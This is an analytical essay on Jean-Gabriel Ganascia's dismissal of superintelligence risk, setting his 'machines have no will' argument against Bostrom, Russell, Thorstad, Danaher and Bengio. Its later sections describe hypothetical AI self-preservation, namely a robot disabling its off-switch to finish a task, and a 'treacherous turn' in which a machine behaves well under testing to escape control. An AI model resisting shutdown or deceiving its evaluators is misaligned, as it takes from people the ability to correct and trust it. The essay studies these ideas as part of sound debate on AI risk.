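# Criticisms of Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's Dismissal of Superintelligence Risk

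## Ganascia's argument that superintelligence is a myth

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist, holds that artificial intelligence (AI) does not threaten humanity's survival and that the fear of machines overtaking people is a myth. He set out this view in a short 2017 book, *Le mythe de la Singularité* ("The Myth of the Singularity"), and in a 2018 article for UNESCO's magazine.

Ganascia works in the field he writes about. His web page, *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia*, lists his training in engineering and philosophy and his position as professor emeritus of computer science at Sorbonne University. He chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, from 2016 to 2021. His research includes computational ethics, the modelling of ethical reasoning with AI. He praises AI as a technology, though he denies that superintelligence is a danger.

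### What he was answering

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and technical change escapes human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring only that AI can do the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person can consistently accept one of these ideas and reject another, for instance by expecting superintelligence but doubting that it will arrive suddenly, or by expecting AGI and thinking it harmless.

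Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist who has worked at Google, did much to popularize the Singularity. He forecast that by 2029 an AI would do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he believes the Singularity is inevitable because of a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technical progress.

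Kurzweil looked forward to all this, but the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates worried about it, and in 2014 Bostrom made the best-known philosophical case for that worry. According to *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom, he reasons that AI research will produce minds that can improve their own cognitive powers, that repeated self-improvement will set off an "intelligence explosion", and that the resulting superintelligence will threaten humanity's existence.

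### The case in the 2017 book

Ganascia wrote the 135-page *Le mythe de la singularité* (2017) for a general readership. In its summary, the publisher calls Kurzweil and Bostrom "technogourous", names Hawking and Gates as eminent people who share their outlook and worry about it, and describes the whole movement as a new millenarianism. The book won a Roberval prize and has been translated into Japanese, Portuguese, Korean and Arabic, according to *GANASCIA Jean-Gabriel*, his profile on the site of SCAI, a Sorbonne research centre.

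In *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* (2025), Philippe Leroux and Serge Larivée of the Université de Montréal base their critique of the Singularity on Ganascia's book and credit it for some of the points they take from it. They largely agree with Ganascia, so their summary is sympathetic.

Moore's law, which goes back to an observation Gordon Moore made in 1965, holds that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil sees the same exponential growth in technical progress generally and extends it to the point where machines surpass people. Leroux and Larivée object that the trend may not continue, since transistors cannot shrink without limit, and that it measures computing power, which is not the same as intelligence. They argue that exponential growth would make data processing more efficient but not more intelligent, because more complexity does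 not create new properties. They also find the forecast contradictory, since its defenders assume an unbroken trend in order to predict a break in history.

They do not cite Ganascia for any of these points, but they do cite him for the related claim that a machine generates no knowledge of its own and only processes what people already know. Their example is software that detects cancer on an X-ray, where the medical knowledge came from doctors. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari (2017) reviews the book briefly and enthusiastically in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers of Artificial Intelligence*. Kurzweil draws one exponential line from the first living things through primates and cities to the personal computer, and Ben-Ari objects that five or six mass extinctions do not fit on it.

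This is a strong argument against Kurzweil's timetable, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will never come. That objection is a general point about extrapolation, not a reply that names Ganascia. There is also a route to the Singularity that depends little on transistor counts, in which an AI designs a more powerful AI, which designs another. Ganascia knows of this route, since Leroux and Larivée cite his book for their description of it.

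Ganascia argues that people believe the forecast because the Singularity is a religious story told in technical terms. Millenarianism is the expectation of an imminent upheaval that ends the present order and opens a new age. The Singularity likewise has an approaching date, a catastrophe or a salvation, and even immortality, in the version where people upload their minds to computers. Ben-Ari credits Ganascia with the parallel to the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world. In an interview about the book, La Réserve Magazine's *Is our human authenticity under threat from artificial intelligence?*, Ganascia traced the fear of a machine takeover to an "ancestral myth of the creature turning against the creator".

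He also seems to think that the superintelligence story costs money. Leroux and Larivée cite the book's example of the Human Brain Project, a plan to simulate the brain on a supercomputer, which the European Union funded with about a billion dollars. More than a hundred researchers protested against the project's governance, aims and cost.

Ganascia's comparison with religion helps explain why the idea of superintelligence appeals to people, but it is a poor test of whether the idea is true. A prediction can resemble the Last Judgement and still be correct, just as people told stories about flying long before anyone built an aeroplane. Ganascia needs another argument to show that superintelligence will not happen.

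Ganascia's sharpest charge is against technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft. He likens those who sound the alarm about the Singularity to *pompiers pyromanes*, arsonist firefighters, who start a fire and then present themselves as the people to put it out. Leroux and Larivée, who take the idea from him, point out that the same people who warn of catastrophe invest enormous sums in projects that might lead to it. Ganascia suggests several motives, including hubris, publicity and political gain. Warnings can serve as publicity because a company that says its product may take over the world is also telling customers that the product works extremely well.

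Ganascia's comparison to an arsonist firefighter gives a fair reason to distrust what companies say about their own machines. But it doesn't apply to everyone he is answering, since Hawking was a physicist and Bostrom a university philosopher, and neither had AI to sell. The comparison also suits his purpose poorly, because when an arsonist firefighter raises the alarm, there is a fire. Both are general objections to arguments from motive, and neither comes from a published reply to Ganascia.

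### The 2018 article: no will, no threat

Most of these arguments are against other people's reasons for believing in the Singularity. Ganascia gives his own reason for thinking that machines are safe in *Artificial intelligence: between myth and reality* (2018), a three-page article in the UNESCO Courier.

Ganascia begins by distinguishing artificial intelligence as a scientific discipline from the idea of an artificial being that has intelligence and competes with humans. Four American researchers launched the discipline, which simulates the various faculties of intelligence on machines, at a summer workshop in 1956. He links the idea of an artificial being to old legends such as the golem, the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life, and says that Hawking, Musk, Kurzweil and the proponents of AGI have revived it. He declines to discuss this idea because, he says, "at least for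 now" it comes from a fertile imagination, "inspired more by science fiction than by any tangible scientific reality".

The history of AI that follows starts with an overconfident prediction. In 1958 Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist, declared that a machine would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 a ten-year-old child beat a computer at chess. Ganascia also records that a program defeated the world champion in 1997, so Simon was right about the event but wrong about the date by about three decades. A reader who looked only at the early failure could easily conclude that people who make predictions about AI deserve little trust.

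Near the end he takes up three fears: that work will run out, that individuals will lose their freedom, and that more intelligent machines will replace humanity. He deals with the last in a few sentences. Machines, he writes, "pose no existential threat to humanity", and the reason lies in a distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A machine has technical autonomy when it goes from taking in information to a decision through material causes, with no person in between. Moral autonomy means having a will of one's own and setting one's own ends. Machines have the first and lack the second. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

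1. The autonomy of a machine is only a chain of material causes that leads from information to a decision.
2. Such a chain does not amount to a will.
3. Without a will, a machine cannot set its own ends, and it stays subject to the objectives that people have assigned to it.
4. So machines pose no existential threat.

To get from the third step to the fourth, Ganascia must assume that a machine pursuing only the objectives people gave it cannot cause a catastrophe on that scale. He leaves this assumption unstated, and Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell reject it. Ganascia acknowledges in passing that machines may "confuse and mislead us" while we make decisions, but he does not count this as a threat, since the machine has no purpose of its own in doing so.

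Ganascia developed the idea of machine autonomy further in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018), written with Catherine Tessier of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the philosopher Thomas Powers. They examine a 2015 open letter, signed by Musk and Hawking among others, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They define autonomy as a machine's ability to function independently of any other agent, with non-trivial behaviour in complex, changing and unpredictable surroundings, a standard that a laser-guided missile already meets. They object that the phrase "killer robot" suggests a machine that intends to kill and is conscious of intending it, when at this stage of the science it makes no sense to attribute intentions to a machine, and they note that nobody speaks of a "killer missile". They argue that the real change with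 the weapons in the letter would be in how an army designates a target, because a rule fixed in advance will select the target instead of a soldier aiming at a particular object, as soldiers have done for centuries.

This is a concrete example of an assigned objective, and Ganascia and colleagues acknowledge that such objectives are hard to write. They argue that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, no machine will learn the difference from the same photographs. They ask who would specify the algorithms, and how anyone would prove that the algorithms comply with international conventions. They conclude that such problems will delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". But if an army deploys the machine anyway, the machine will act on a rule that fits the world badly, and it can do a great deal of harm without any will of its own.

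### Two concessions

In his 2018 Courier article, Ganascia concedes a lot about what machines can do, and his critics have to account for this. "Machines are exceeding our cognitive faculties in most fields", he writes, and he thinks computers can help to analyse and reconstruct most dimensions of intelligence, "except perhaps humour". His examples include winning at chess and Go, identifying one face among tens of millions, proving mathematical theorems, and diagnosing melanoma from photographs, which he says machines do better than dermatologists.

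Ganascia also concedes that the conjecture on which AI was founded remains open. It holds that people can describe every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, precisely enough to programme a computer to reproduce it. He says that in more than sixty years nothing has disproved the conjecture or conclusively proved it, and he calls it "open and full of potential". If the conjecture is true, AGI in the ordinary sense is possible in principle, so Ganascia cannot consistently hold both that the question is open and that AGI is impossible. He does not quite do so. His qualification "at least for now" leaves room for a change of mind, and the AGI he dismisses as science fiction is a rival to humanity, not a program with a very wide range of skills.

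Ganascia's argument therefore depends far more on machines lacking a will than on any limit to their capability. He could accept that a machine outperforms people at every task and still deny that it endangers them, so long as it has no goals of its own. A critic who only lists what AI has learned to do since 2018 does not address that argument.

Some of his statements don't fit this reading. In the La Réserve Magazine interview he says that machines will not start imagining things or writing great novels, and that they are intelligent only because people give them intelligence. The claim that Leroux and Larivée take from the book, that machines generate no knowledge, would also be a limit on capability. But the UNESCO Courier article describes machine learning as constructing knowledge automatically from masses of data, and in the interview he says much the same about Big Data. His view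 of machines' abilities seems less settled than his view that they cannot want anything.

### The dangers he accepts

Ganascia thinks AI can cause harm. He expects automation to transform many trades and eventually eliminate some, although he thinks work as a whole is changing and requiring new skills, not disappearing. He thinks individual freedom can survive AI "so long as we remain vigilant" about intrusions into private life, but he sounds more worried in the interview. There he says that a machine can recognise millions of faces with 99% precision, and that a city could connect one to its traffic lights and fine everyone who steps off the pavement in the wrong place. Without ethical questioning, he warns, such uses could turn society into "a living nightmare". Musk proposes memory implants to help people keep up with computers. Ganascia doubts they are feasible and would avoid them at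 all costs if they were, because whoever controlled the device could plant or erase whatever they liked. His largest worry is political, because forces in the digital world have enormous power without having to account for their actions, whereas democratic states have territories and strict rules.

In each of these cases, a company, a government or some other group of people does the harm, and the machine is their tool. This fits the argument about will and helps explain his confidence that humans "will always maintain power over the decisions to be taken". Earlier in the same interview, however, he asks whether people will keep their freedom to decide when facing engines better informed and more experienced than they are, and he offers no answer there.

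## How reviewers and opponents received the argument

Most people who wrote about *Le mythe de la Singularité* liked it. They discussed its attack on Kurzweil and the technology companies, but hardly any examined the claim that a machine without a will cannot threaten humanity. People in France who believe that superintelligence is near or that AI could cause a catastrophe mostly argue with people other than Ganascia.

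### Short notices

La Vie des idées, a French online journal of book reviews, mentioned Ganascia's book twice in January 2018, both times in passing. On 19 January, a reviewer of a book by the philosopher Catherine Malabou listed Ganascia's book among the previous year's notable works on AI. On 25 January, another contributor, writing about transhumanism (the movement to extend human abilities through technology), credited Ganascia with disposing of the fear that an AI might escape human control. The contributor gave this point only half a sentence, though it is the part of his case that matters most for existential risk. The article also grouped the book with other "more or less indignant or ironic" responses to transhumanist ideas and added that transhumanism had so far received little properly philosophical analysis.

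The United Protestant Church of France has put online a 2016–2017 lecture series (EPUdF, 2023) in which one lecturer recommended the book in a footnote, calling it very interesting and damaging to the idea of the Singularity. The preceding footnote cites a report in *Nature* that chip makers would soon stop pursuing Moore's law, so the lecturer probably had Kurzweil's forecast in mind.

Ben-Ari is warmer, calling the book "a happy event" and a cold shower for pseudo-scientists in a 2017 post on Le blog de Benari. He takes Ganascia's comparison with religion further, describing the Singularity's promoters as apostles of a modern monotheism with a scientific sheen. He counters their promise of immortality with an analysis in which the growth of life expectancy seems to be slowing, but people who hope to upload their minds aren't relying on that trend. He doesn't discuss whether people could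 control a superintelligent machine.

Ganascia's later and longer book, *Servitudes virtuelles*, also had a friendly reception. The philosopher Roger-Pol Droit reviewed it together with an essay on the benevolence of machines in *Vivre parmi les machines intelligentes*, and called both subtle and imaginative. Droit is concerned with machines that watch over people and may replace their inner life, which is closer to the dangers Ganascia accepts than to the superintelligence risk he dismisses.

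### Three tests from the philosophy and sociology of science

Leroux and Larivée give Ganascia far more attention than any of these reviewers do. Larivée has also written about the paranormal and scientific illiteracy. The two check the Singularity against well-known accounts of what science is, much as a sceptic might do with astrology.

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described science as a succession of paradigms, frameworks that scientists replace when too many puzzles remain unsolved. Leroux and Larivée point out that in the Singularity its promoters describe, robots would keep making discoveries forever without human help and would eventually solve every puzzle. Nothing would then force another change of paradigm, so Leroux and Larivée conclude that the promoters have abandoned one of the foundations of science.

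This argument seems to draw more from Kuhn than his work supports. He described how people have done science so far, and a forecast isn't false just because that pattern would end if it came true. Bostrom's argument also doesn't require a machine that can answer everything. A machine that outthinks people could still run into puzzles and change its paradigm to solve them.

Leroux and Larivée make better use of Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. They complain that the Singularity comes in so many forms, from uploaded minds to conscious robots, and with so many dates, that it explains nothing. They have a point about the undated version, since no year can refute the claim that superintelligence will come some day. But disagreement among forecasters doesn't make each forecast untestable. One of the dates they list,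 which they attribute to the writer Vernor Vinge, is 2023, and a forecast with a date can be checked. A warning about a risk also isn't quite a scientific theory, and it can justify precautions against events nobody can predict, just as people insure their houses against fire.

They borrow the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of disinterestedness, that scientists should work to increase knowledge and not for private reward, and think the Singularity's promoters break it. They then add to Ganascia's account of motives by suggesting that companies warn the public about their creations to keep its trust, which is easy in an age when opinion counts for more than evidence. In their view, a company has much to gain from raising the alarm and little to lose, because everyone is relieved if nothing happens. They cite the year 2000 bug as a precedent, but it is an awkward one because programmers,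 prompted partly by the alarm, spent years correcting the date fault before it could do much damage.

Leroux and Larivée also think the public is becoming easier to persuade. In studies of English schoolchildren, the share who had mastered reasoning with proportions fell from about 20% in 1976 to under 5% in 2006, and they connect this with a slight fall in IQ scores in about twenty countries. They argue that people who find abstract reasoning hard will more readily believe that machines are about to replace them, and will resist less when employers automate their jobs. They offer no evidence that weaker reasoners believe in the Singularity more than others do, and some of the people who worry about it most are computer scientists.

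They offer much less on control. They agree with Ganascia that AIs become dangerous only when people use them maliciously, but they don't argue for this claim. Their closest attempt is a response to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who suggests that AI is an agent and not a mere tool because it makes decisions with some independence. They answer that a self-driving car would be stuck if it had a flat tyre. This example concerns what the car can do, and a machine with quite limited abilities can still make harmful decisions.

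One of their own examples, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, doesn't fit their rule very well. Tay learned from messages on Twitter and began making racist remarks within 24 hours. Microsoft had no malicious purpose, though some of the Twitter users may have had one.

Leroux and Larivée mention Bostrom only once, in a list of futurists taken from Ganascia, and never mention Russell. They also claim that promoters of the Singularity rarely bring up nuclear war or global warming. That isn't true of Bostrom, who co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a book with chapters on both.

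### Critics from other directions

Some of Ganascia's critics think he is too gentle with technology. The substantive charge in *Le Jean-Gabriel illustré*, an undated satirical pamphlet by the French anti-industrial group Pièces et main d'œuvre, is that the newspaper *Le Monde* treats him as the voice of science and moderation. The group argues that his moderate criticism accompanies the technocracy he comments on without ever opposing it.

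The charge against Ganascia concerns his public role, not whether his claims about machines are true, so someone could accept it and still agree with him that the Singularity is a myth. It has some basis, since he has praised AI and spent years leading the CNRS ethics committee.

The pamphleteer reports that transhumanists have also objected to Ganascia. The treasurer of the French transhumanist association wrote a reading note that discusses, among other works, *Ce matin, maman a été téléchargée* ("This Morning, Mum Was Uploaded"), a 2019 novel Ganascia published under the name Gabriel Naëj. The pamphleteer has the impression that the association's hard-liners think little of Ganascia and his work, though a low opinion of a novel doesn't bear on his argument about superintelligence.

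A more general transhumanist complaint bears on Ganascia's argument, although it is not a reply to him. In another lecture from the EPUdF series, apparently by Marc Roux of the same association, the speaker says that French-language critics remain fascinated by the radical transhumanism of the movement's first years. He says that by the late 1990s many of its activists and thinkers had adopted less radical and more progressive positions, and that in 1998 they founded the World Transhumanist Association. If the speaker is right, critics who treat Kurzweil as representative of the movement misrepresent it. But Kurzweil published his best-known book on the Singularity in 2005, well after this change, and found a large audience, so Ganascia had good reason to answer him even if many transhumanists had become less radical.

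### People who hold the opposite view

Paul Jorion, a Belgian anthropologist and economist who has also worked on AI, believes that the Singularity has already happened. He told Ribot (2024), in *With AI, we have invented a machine that is more intelligent*, that it happened on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI launched GPT-4. The interviewer's definition of the Singularity in L'Écho's *With AI, we have created something that is more intelligent* (2024) goes further than most because it includes the idea that AI "even acquires consciousness".

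Jorion relies largely on striking episodes. In one, Anthropic's model Claude 3 found a line about pizza toppings that an engineer had hidden among technical documents, and responded that someone had probably put it there as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. Jorion also argues that progress speeds up once people are no longer involved. His example is a Go program that learned only by playing against itself and then beat its predecessor, which had studied human games, by 100 games to none.

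Jorion defines the singularity in the usual way, as the point at which people lose control of technological development. By that definition, it is hard to see how it happened on 14 March 2023. People went on deciding which models to build, and Jorion himself says that the essential thing is to "define what we want to do". He seems to mean mainly that a machine had become more intelligent than people, which was a bold claim about GPT-4.

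Jorion doesn't name Ganascia in the Ribot interview, and he offers a rival thesis rather than a rebuttal. The two men disagree about the Singularity, but neither expects AI to wipe out humanity. Jorion tells Ribot that he doesn't take seriously the argument that AI has an interest in exterminating human beings as vermin. In *The Prince and the Honest Man Facing the Singularity*, Jorion (2024) suggests that the belief in such a threat may come from a deep-seated fear of anything new and from pessimism about our own species. Ganascia explains the fear similarly, tracing it to an ancestral myth. A person can evidently believe that the Singularity has arrived without expecting machines to destroy humanity, so Ganascia's claim that machines are safe doesn't depend on his claim that the Singularity is a myth. Both men also picture the danger as a machine that wants to be rid of people, which is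 not what worries Bostrom and Russell.

Thibaut Giraud, a philosopher known on YouTube as Monsieur Phi, disputes a different part of the sceptical case. In *Robots parleurs*, Anselin (2026) reviews Giraud's book on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Giraud opens with the thesis that humans have lost their monopoly on language. Anselin explains that these models seem to build an internal representation of the subject at hand, instead of repeating fragments of learned text at random.

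This argument contradicts Leroux and Larivée, who think a chatbot answers without understanding what its sentences mean. They use the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook so well that he gives correct written answers to questions in Chinese. The argument also somewhat weakens the claim, which they take from Ganascia, that a machine only processes what people already know. But it is a general argument about language models, not a reply to Ganascia, and it doesn't address his main argument, since a machine could understand every word it produces and still want nothing.

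French AI-safety groups also disagree with Ganascia, but they criticised the government's 2024 commission on AI, not his book, for passing over severe risks. Ganascia was not on the commission, whose members included Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create the voice assistant Siri. In April 2026 the doctor and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre challenged Julia's reassuring view of AI, telling a National Assembly inquiry that people were massively underestimating the technology.

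### Why so few people have replied

Bostrom, Russell and the large AI-risk organisations do not seem to have replied to Ganascia in full. Language is probably part of the reason. The book has been translated, but apparently not into English, so English-speaking readers have little more than the UNESCO article and the paper on killer robots.

The kind of book Ganascia wrote must matter too. It is short and popular, and much of it is about Kurzweil, whose timetable Bostrom and Russell have no need to defend. Several French reviewers discussed it as a contribution to the debate on transhumanism, which is more about immortality and uploaded minds than about how to give a machine the right goals. This may have made AI-safety researchers less likely to notice the book.

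The silence is therefore poor evidence of how good his argument is. People who worry about AI have answered much the same argument when a more famous sceptic made it in English. In 2019 Russell publicly debated LeCun, who holds that a machine will have no drive to dominate people unless someone builds one in.

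## Whether Ganascia answers Bostrom and Russell

The word "Singularity" covers two separate arguments. One is a forecast that machine intelligence will improve itself at an explosive rate. The other is that a very capable machine would be hard to correct if its objective were misspecified, meaning that it left out or misstated something its designers care about. Ganascia's objections to Kurzweil mostly concern the forecast. He says little about control, Russell's main worry, beyond claiming that machines have no will of their own.

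### The forecast of explosive growth

Bostrom relies on the forecast to some extent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he says that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine does its own design work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty also falls in inverse proportion to its intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent improves four times as fast. The philosopher Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that, under these assumptions, the first doubling would take seven and a half months. The machine would be a thousand times as intelligent as at the start just before the end of the eighteenth month, and its intelligence would become infinite at the end of that month.

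Bostrom appeals to Moore's law as evidence that improvement gets easier. He supposes that a machine's capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort stays roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort grew greatly, and that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Capacity is also a poor measure of intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in playing strength.

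Leroux and Larivée make a similar point about transistors, but Thorstad applies it to the equation Bostrom uses. He adds that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks also limit speed gains. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times faster.

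Thorstad argues that the people who predict an intelligence explosion haven't given strong enough evidence for it, though he doesn't say that one is physically impossible. He argues that without an explosion, it is harder to show that one machine would suddenly outclass everybody, and people would have more time to react to slower progress. Anyone who still predicts an existential catastrophe then has to show how a less powerful machine could cause it. Thorstad notes that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of that.

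So a sceptic about growth has a partial answer to Bostrom, though Thorstad leaves the rest of Bostrom's argument standing.

### Why a machine needs no will to resist correction

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher sets out Bostrom's argument in three premises. The first is that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Fast growth matters most to this premise. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The third is instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Even without hating anyone, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would have a use for the matter in human bodies.

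*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, illustrates orthogonality with an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The goal sounds absurd for a person but is consistent with high intelligence, because intelligence in this sense only measures how well an agent achieves its goals. Danaher has some sympathy for the opposite view, that a more intelligent agent would be more likely to discover moral truths and act on them. Ganascia can hardly rely on this view, because if machines pursue whatever objectives people assign to them, a very intelligent machine can have a very stupid objective.

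Russell's version of the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) needs fewer assumptions. Engineers usually build an AI system to pursue a fixed objective, and people are bad at stating what they want. The philosopher Daniel Andler and the robotics researcher Mehdi Khamassi give a small example in *IA, quo vadis ?* (2025). A roboticist who asks only that a robot move an object as fast as possible may find that it throws the object and breaks it. The roboticist then has to add rules that any person would take for granted, such as not breaking things, not bumping into people and not unplugging the computers in the room.

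Such an omission matters more as machines become more capable. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, repeats a comparison of Russell's. He writes that people are driving gorillas to extinction as a side effect of pursuing other goals, such as profit, though nobody aims to kill them off.

A broken object is easy to replace, and an engineer can correct a robot's instructions. The worry becomes serious if the machine has a reason to prevent the correction. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot has a 95% chance of success if people leave it on, and that there is a 10% chance that someone switches it off first. Its overall chance of success is then 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, so preventing the switch-off would raise it by 9.5 percentage points.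 A robot that always takes the action most likely to deliver the coffee will therefore disable the switch if it can, unless doing so lowers its chance of success by at least that much.

More generally, suppose a machine would succeed with probability *p* if it stayed on, but has a chance *q* of being switched off before it finishes. Making sure it stays on raises its probability of success by *p* × *q*. The formula is the same whether the goal is fetching coffee, making paperclips or curing a disease, which is why so many different goals lead to the same intermediate goal of staying on.

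The robot in this example has only technical autonomy in Ganascia's sense, with no will of its own. It has an objective that a person gave it, an estimate of what each action will lead to, and a rule for choosing between actions. The example does assume that the robot can take the switch into account and interfere with it. It also leaves open whether the robot would succeed against people trying to stop it, and Thorstad's doubts about capability still apply there.

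### Russell's remedy

Russell doesn't conclude that people should stop building capable machines. In "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper, he and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, with two other colleagues, proposed making the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a machine is considering an act that it estimates is worth +10 to people with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

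- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Letting an informed person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the act if it is good and switches the machine off if it is bad.

The machine does best by leaving the switch alone and waiting for the person.

Waiting only helps if the person is a good enough judge. If the person is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is less than the value of acting at once when *e* exceeds 0.4, the machine's own chance of being wrong about the act. By the same arithmetic, a machine that is 99% confident in an act should wait only for a person who is wrong less than 1% of the time. A machine that treats its objective as complete and certain has no reason to wait.

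### What Ganascia's premise leaves open

Ganascia wrote in the UNESCO Courier that machines "remain subjugated to the objectives that we have assigned to them". He offers this as a reason for calm, but Russell's worry starts from the same premise, so it can't refute Russell. A machine entirely subject to an objective can still resist the people who set it, because people notice their mistakes and change their minds while the objective stays fixed. This general argument applies to what Ganascia wrote, but no critic seems to have made it against him by name in print.

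Andler and Khamassi start from much the same position as Ganascia and take it further. They cite his book only for its account of why AI companies sound alarmed, which is partly to make themselves indispensable experts when governments think about regulation. They distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. An "autonomous" submarine sent to recover something from a wreck has the derived kind, because it works out its own route but its operator decided to send it and chose its mission. They say an AI would seem to be truly dangerous only if it had original autonomy, and they find it hard to give any substance to the idea that a machine could have it.

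They also say that derived autonomy now includes robots that choose their own sub-goals, even though a person still sets the final goal. A robot meant to become unbeatable at chess may decide to recharge its battery first and then practise handling the pieces. Recharging is harmless, but it is a small case of a machine maintaining its own power supply because its task requires it, and Bostrom's argument requires no other kind of motive.

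Engineers have good reasons to allow this freedom. Andler and Khamassi describe robots searching a large maze for an exit to the north. If the programmer rewards robots for getting closer to the exit, those that explore southwards score badly, even when the only way out begins with a long detour south. The objective looks sensible but is wrong, and adding a reward for trying new routes solves the problem by letting the robots explore more freely.

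Andler and Khamassi accept Russell's point that the more autonomy people give a machine, the greater the risk that it will act against human values. They also think current language models are too opaque for anyone to guarantee that the models will follow the rules they are given. They still consider the fear that machines will subjugate or eradicate humanity exaggerated, and worry more about the few people who control the technology. Their conclusion is close to Ganascia's, but they reach it after admitting that a machine without original autonomy can go wrong, a possibility he doesn't discuss in the Courier.

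### Testing the machine and unplugging it

Ganascia could still be right if people would reliably notice a bad objective and correct it in time. One proposal is to test the machine in a closed, simulated environment and release it only after it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom objects that a sufficiently intelligent machine with harmful goals might realise that people were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it. He calls this the "treacherous turn".

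Danaher compares this reply to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that much suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and a good God would not allow it. Sceptical theists answer that people know too little to draw that conclusion, since God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that his critics can't conclude a machine is safe because it seems safe, since it may have plans that its testers can't detect.

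Danaher thinks this could weaken Bostrom's case or strengthen it. If no amount of good behaviour counts as evidence of safety, Bostrom's standards of argument may be too loose, since they let a bare possibility outweigh any evidence. Or people may have an extra reason to share Bostrom's worry about such machines. Danaher wants the two sides to settle what they will accept as showing that something is possible or probable. He is sympathetic to Bostrom and says that legitimate concerns about AI risk can easily survive his own criticism.

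Both Danaher and Ganascia compare fear of superintelligence with religion, but Danaher's comparison is the stronger criticism because he uses it to question whether anyone should accept a particular inference in Bostrom's book, while Ganascia uses his to explain where the fear might come from. Danaher knows the more familiar comparison, in which sceptics mock the Singularity as a "Rapture of the nerds", and deliberately avoids it.

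The other proposal is to unplug the machine if it turns out to be dangerous. Bengio lists several reasons why this might fail. The machine might gain power quickly or without anyone noticing, and software is easy to copy. People who depend on its services might also resist switching it off. That problem would arise even if the machine did nothing to protect itself.

In his FAQ, written in the period of GPT-4, Bengio breaks the risk into four probabilities. The first is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford. The second is that, if they do, somebody will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic. The third is that somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The fourth is that existing defences will fail. He estimates the overall risk by multiplying the first probability by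 the chance that at least one of the next two things happens, and then by the fourth.

Ganascia's argument about will hardly changes any of these numbers. It doesn't affect the second question, because someone with a catastrophic order to give would want a perfectly obedient machine. Ganascia might fairly answer that the threat in such a case comes from a person, but that wouldn't reduce the danger.

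Bengio partly agrees with Ganascia on one point. He is "quite confident" that people could build safe superhuman AI that only answered questions and had no goals or autonomy of its own. But he doubts that people would keep it that way, since a fairly simple program can turn a question-answering system into one that acts. Auto-GPT had already done this with ChatGPT, putting it to work on tasks of its own.

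### Is it a straw man?

Ganascia can be defended on several grounds against the charge of attacking a straw man, a weakened version of an opponent's argument. He rejects the idea of machines as rivals with a will and ends of their own, which is a relevant reply to some popular warnings about machines that decide to get rid of us. He also places responsibility on the people who set the objectives, which stops a company or an army from blaming its software. His main target was the public story of the Singularity, which he could fairly criticise without reviewing the whole academic literature. Even specialists don't always separate the singularity hypothesis from Bostrom and Russell's argument. Thorstad, for example, counts Russell's 2019 book among the defences of that hypothesis.

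These points justify Ganascia's choice of target more than they support his conclusion. A badly designed bridge can collapse even though its engineers are responsible for it. In the UNESCO Courier, Ganascia goes beyond rejecting the popular story and says that machines pose no existential threat, "contrary to what some people claim", without saying who those people are or how they argue. Elsewhere in the article he names Hawking, Musk and Kurzweil, but not Bostrom or Russell.

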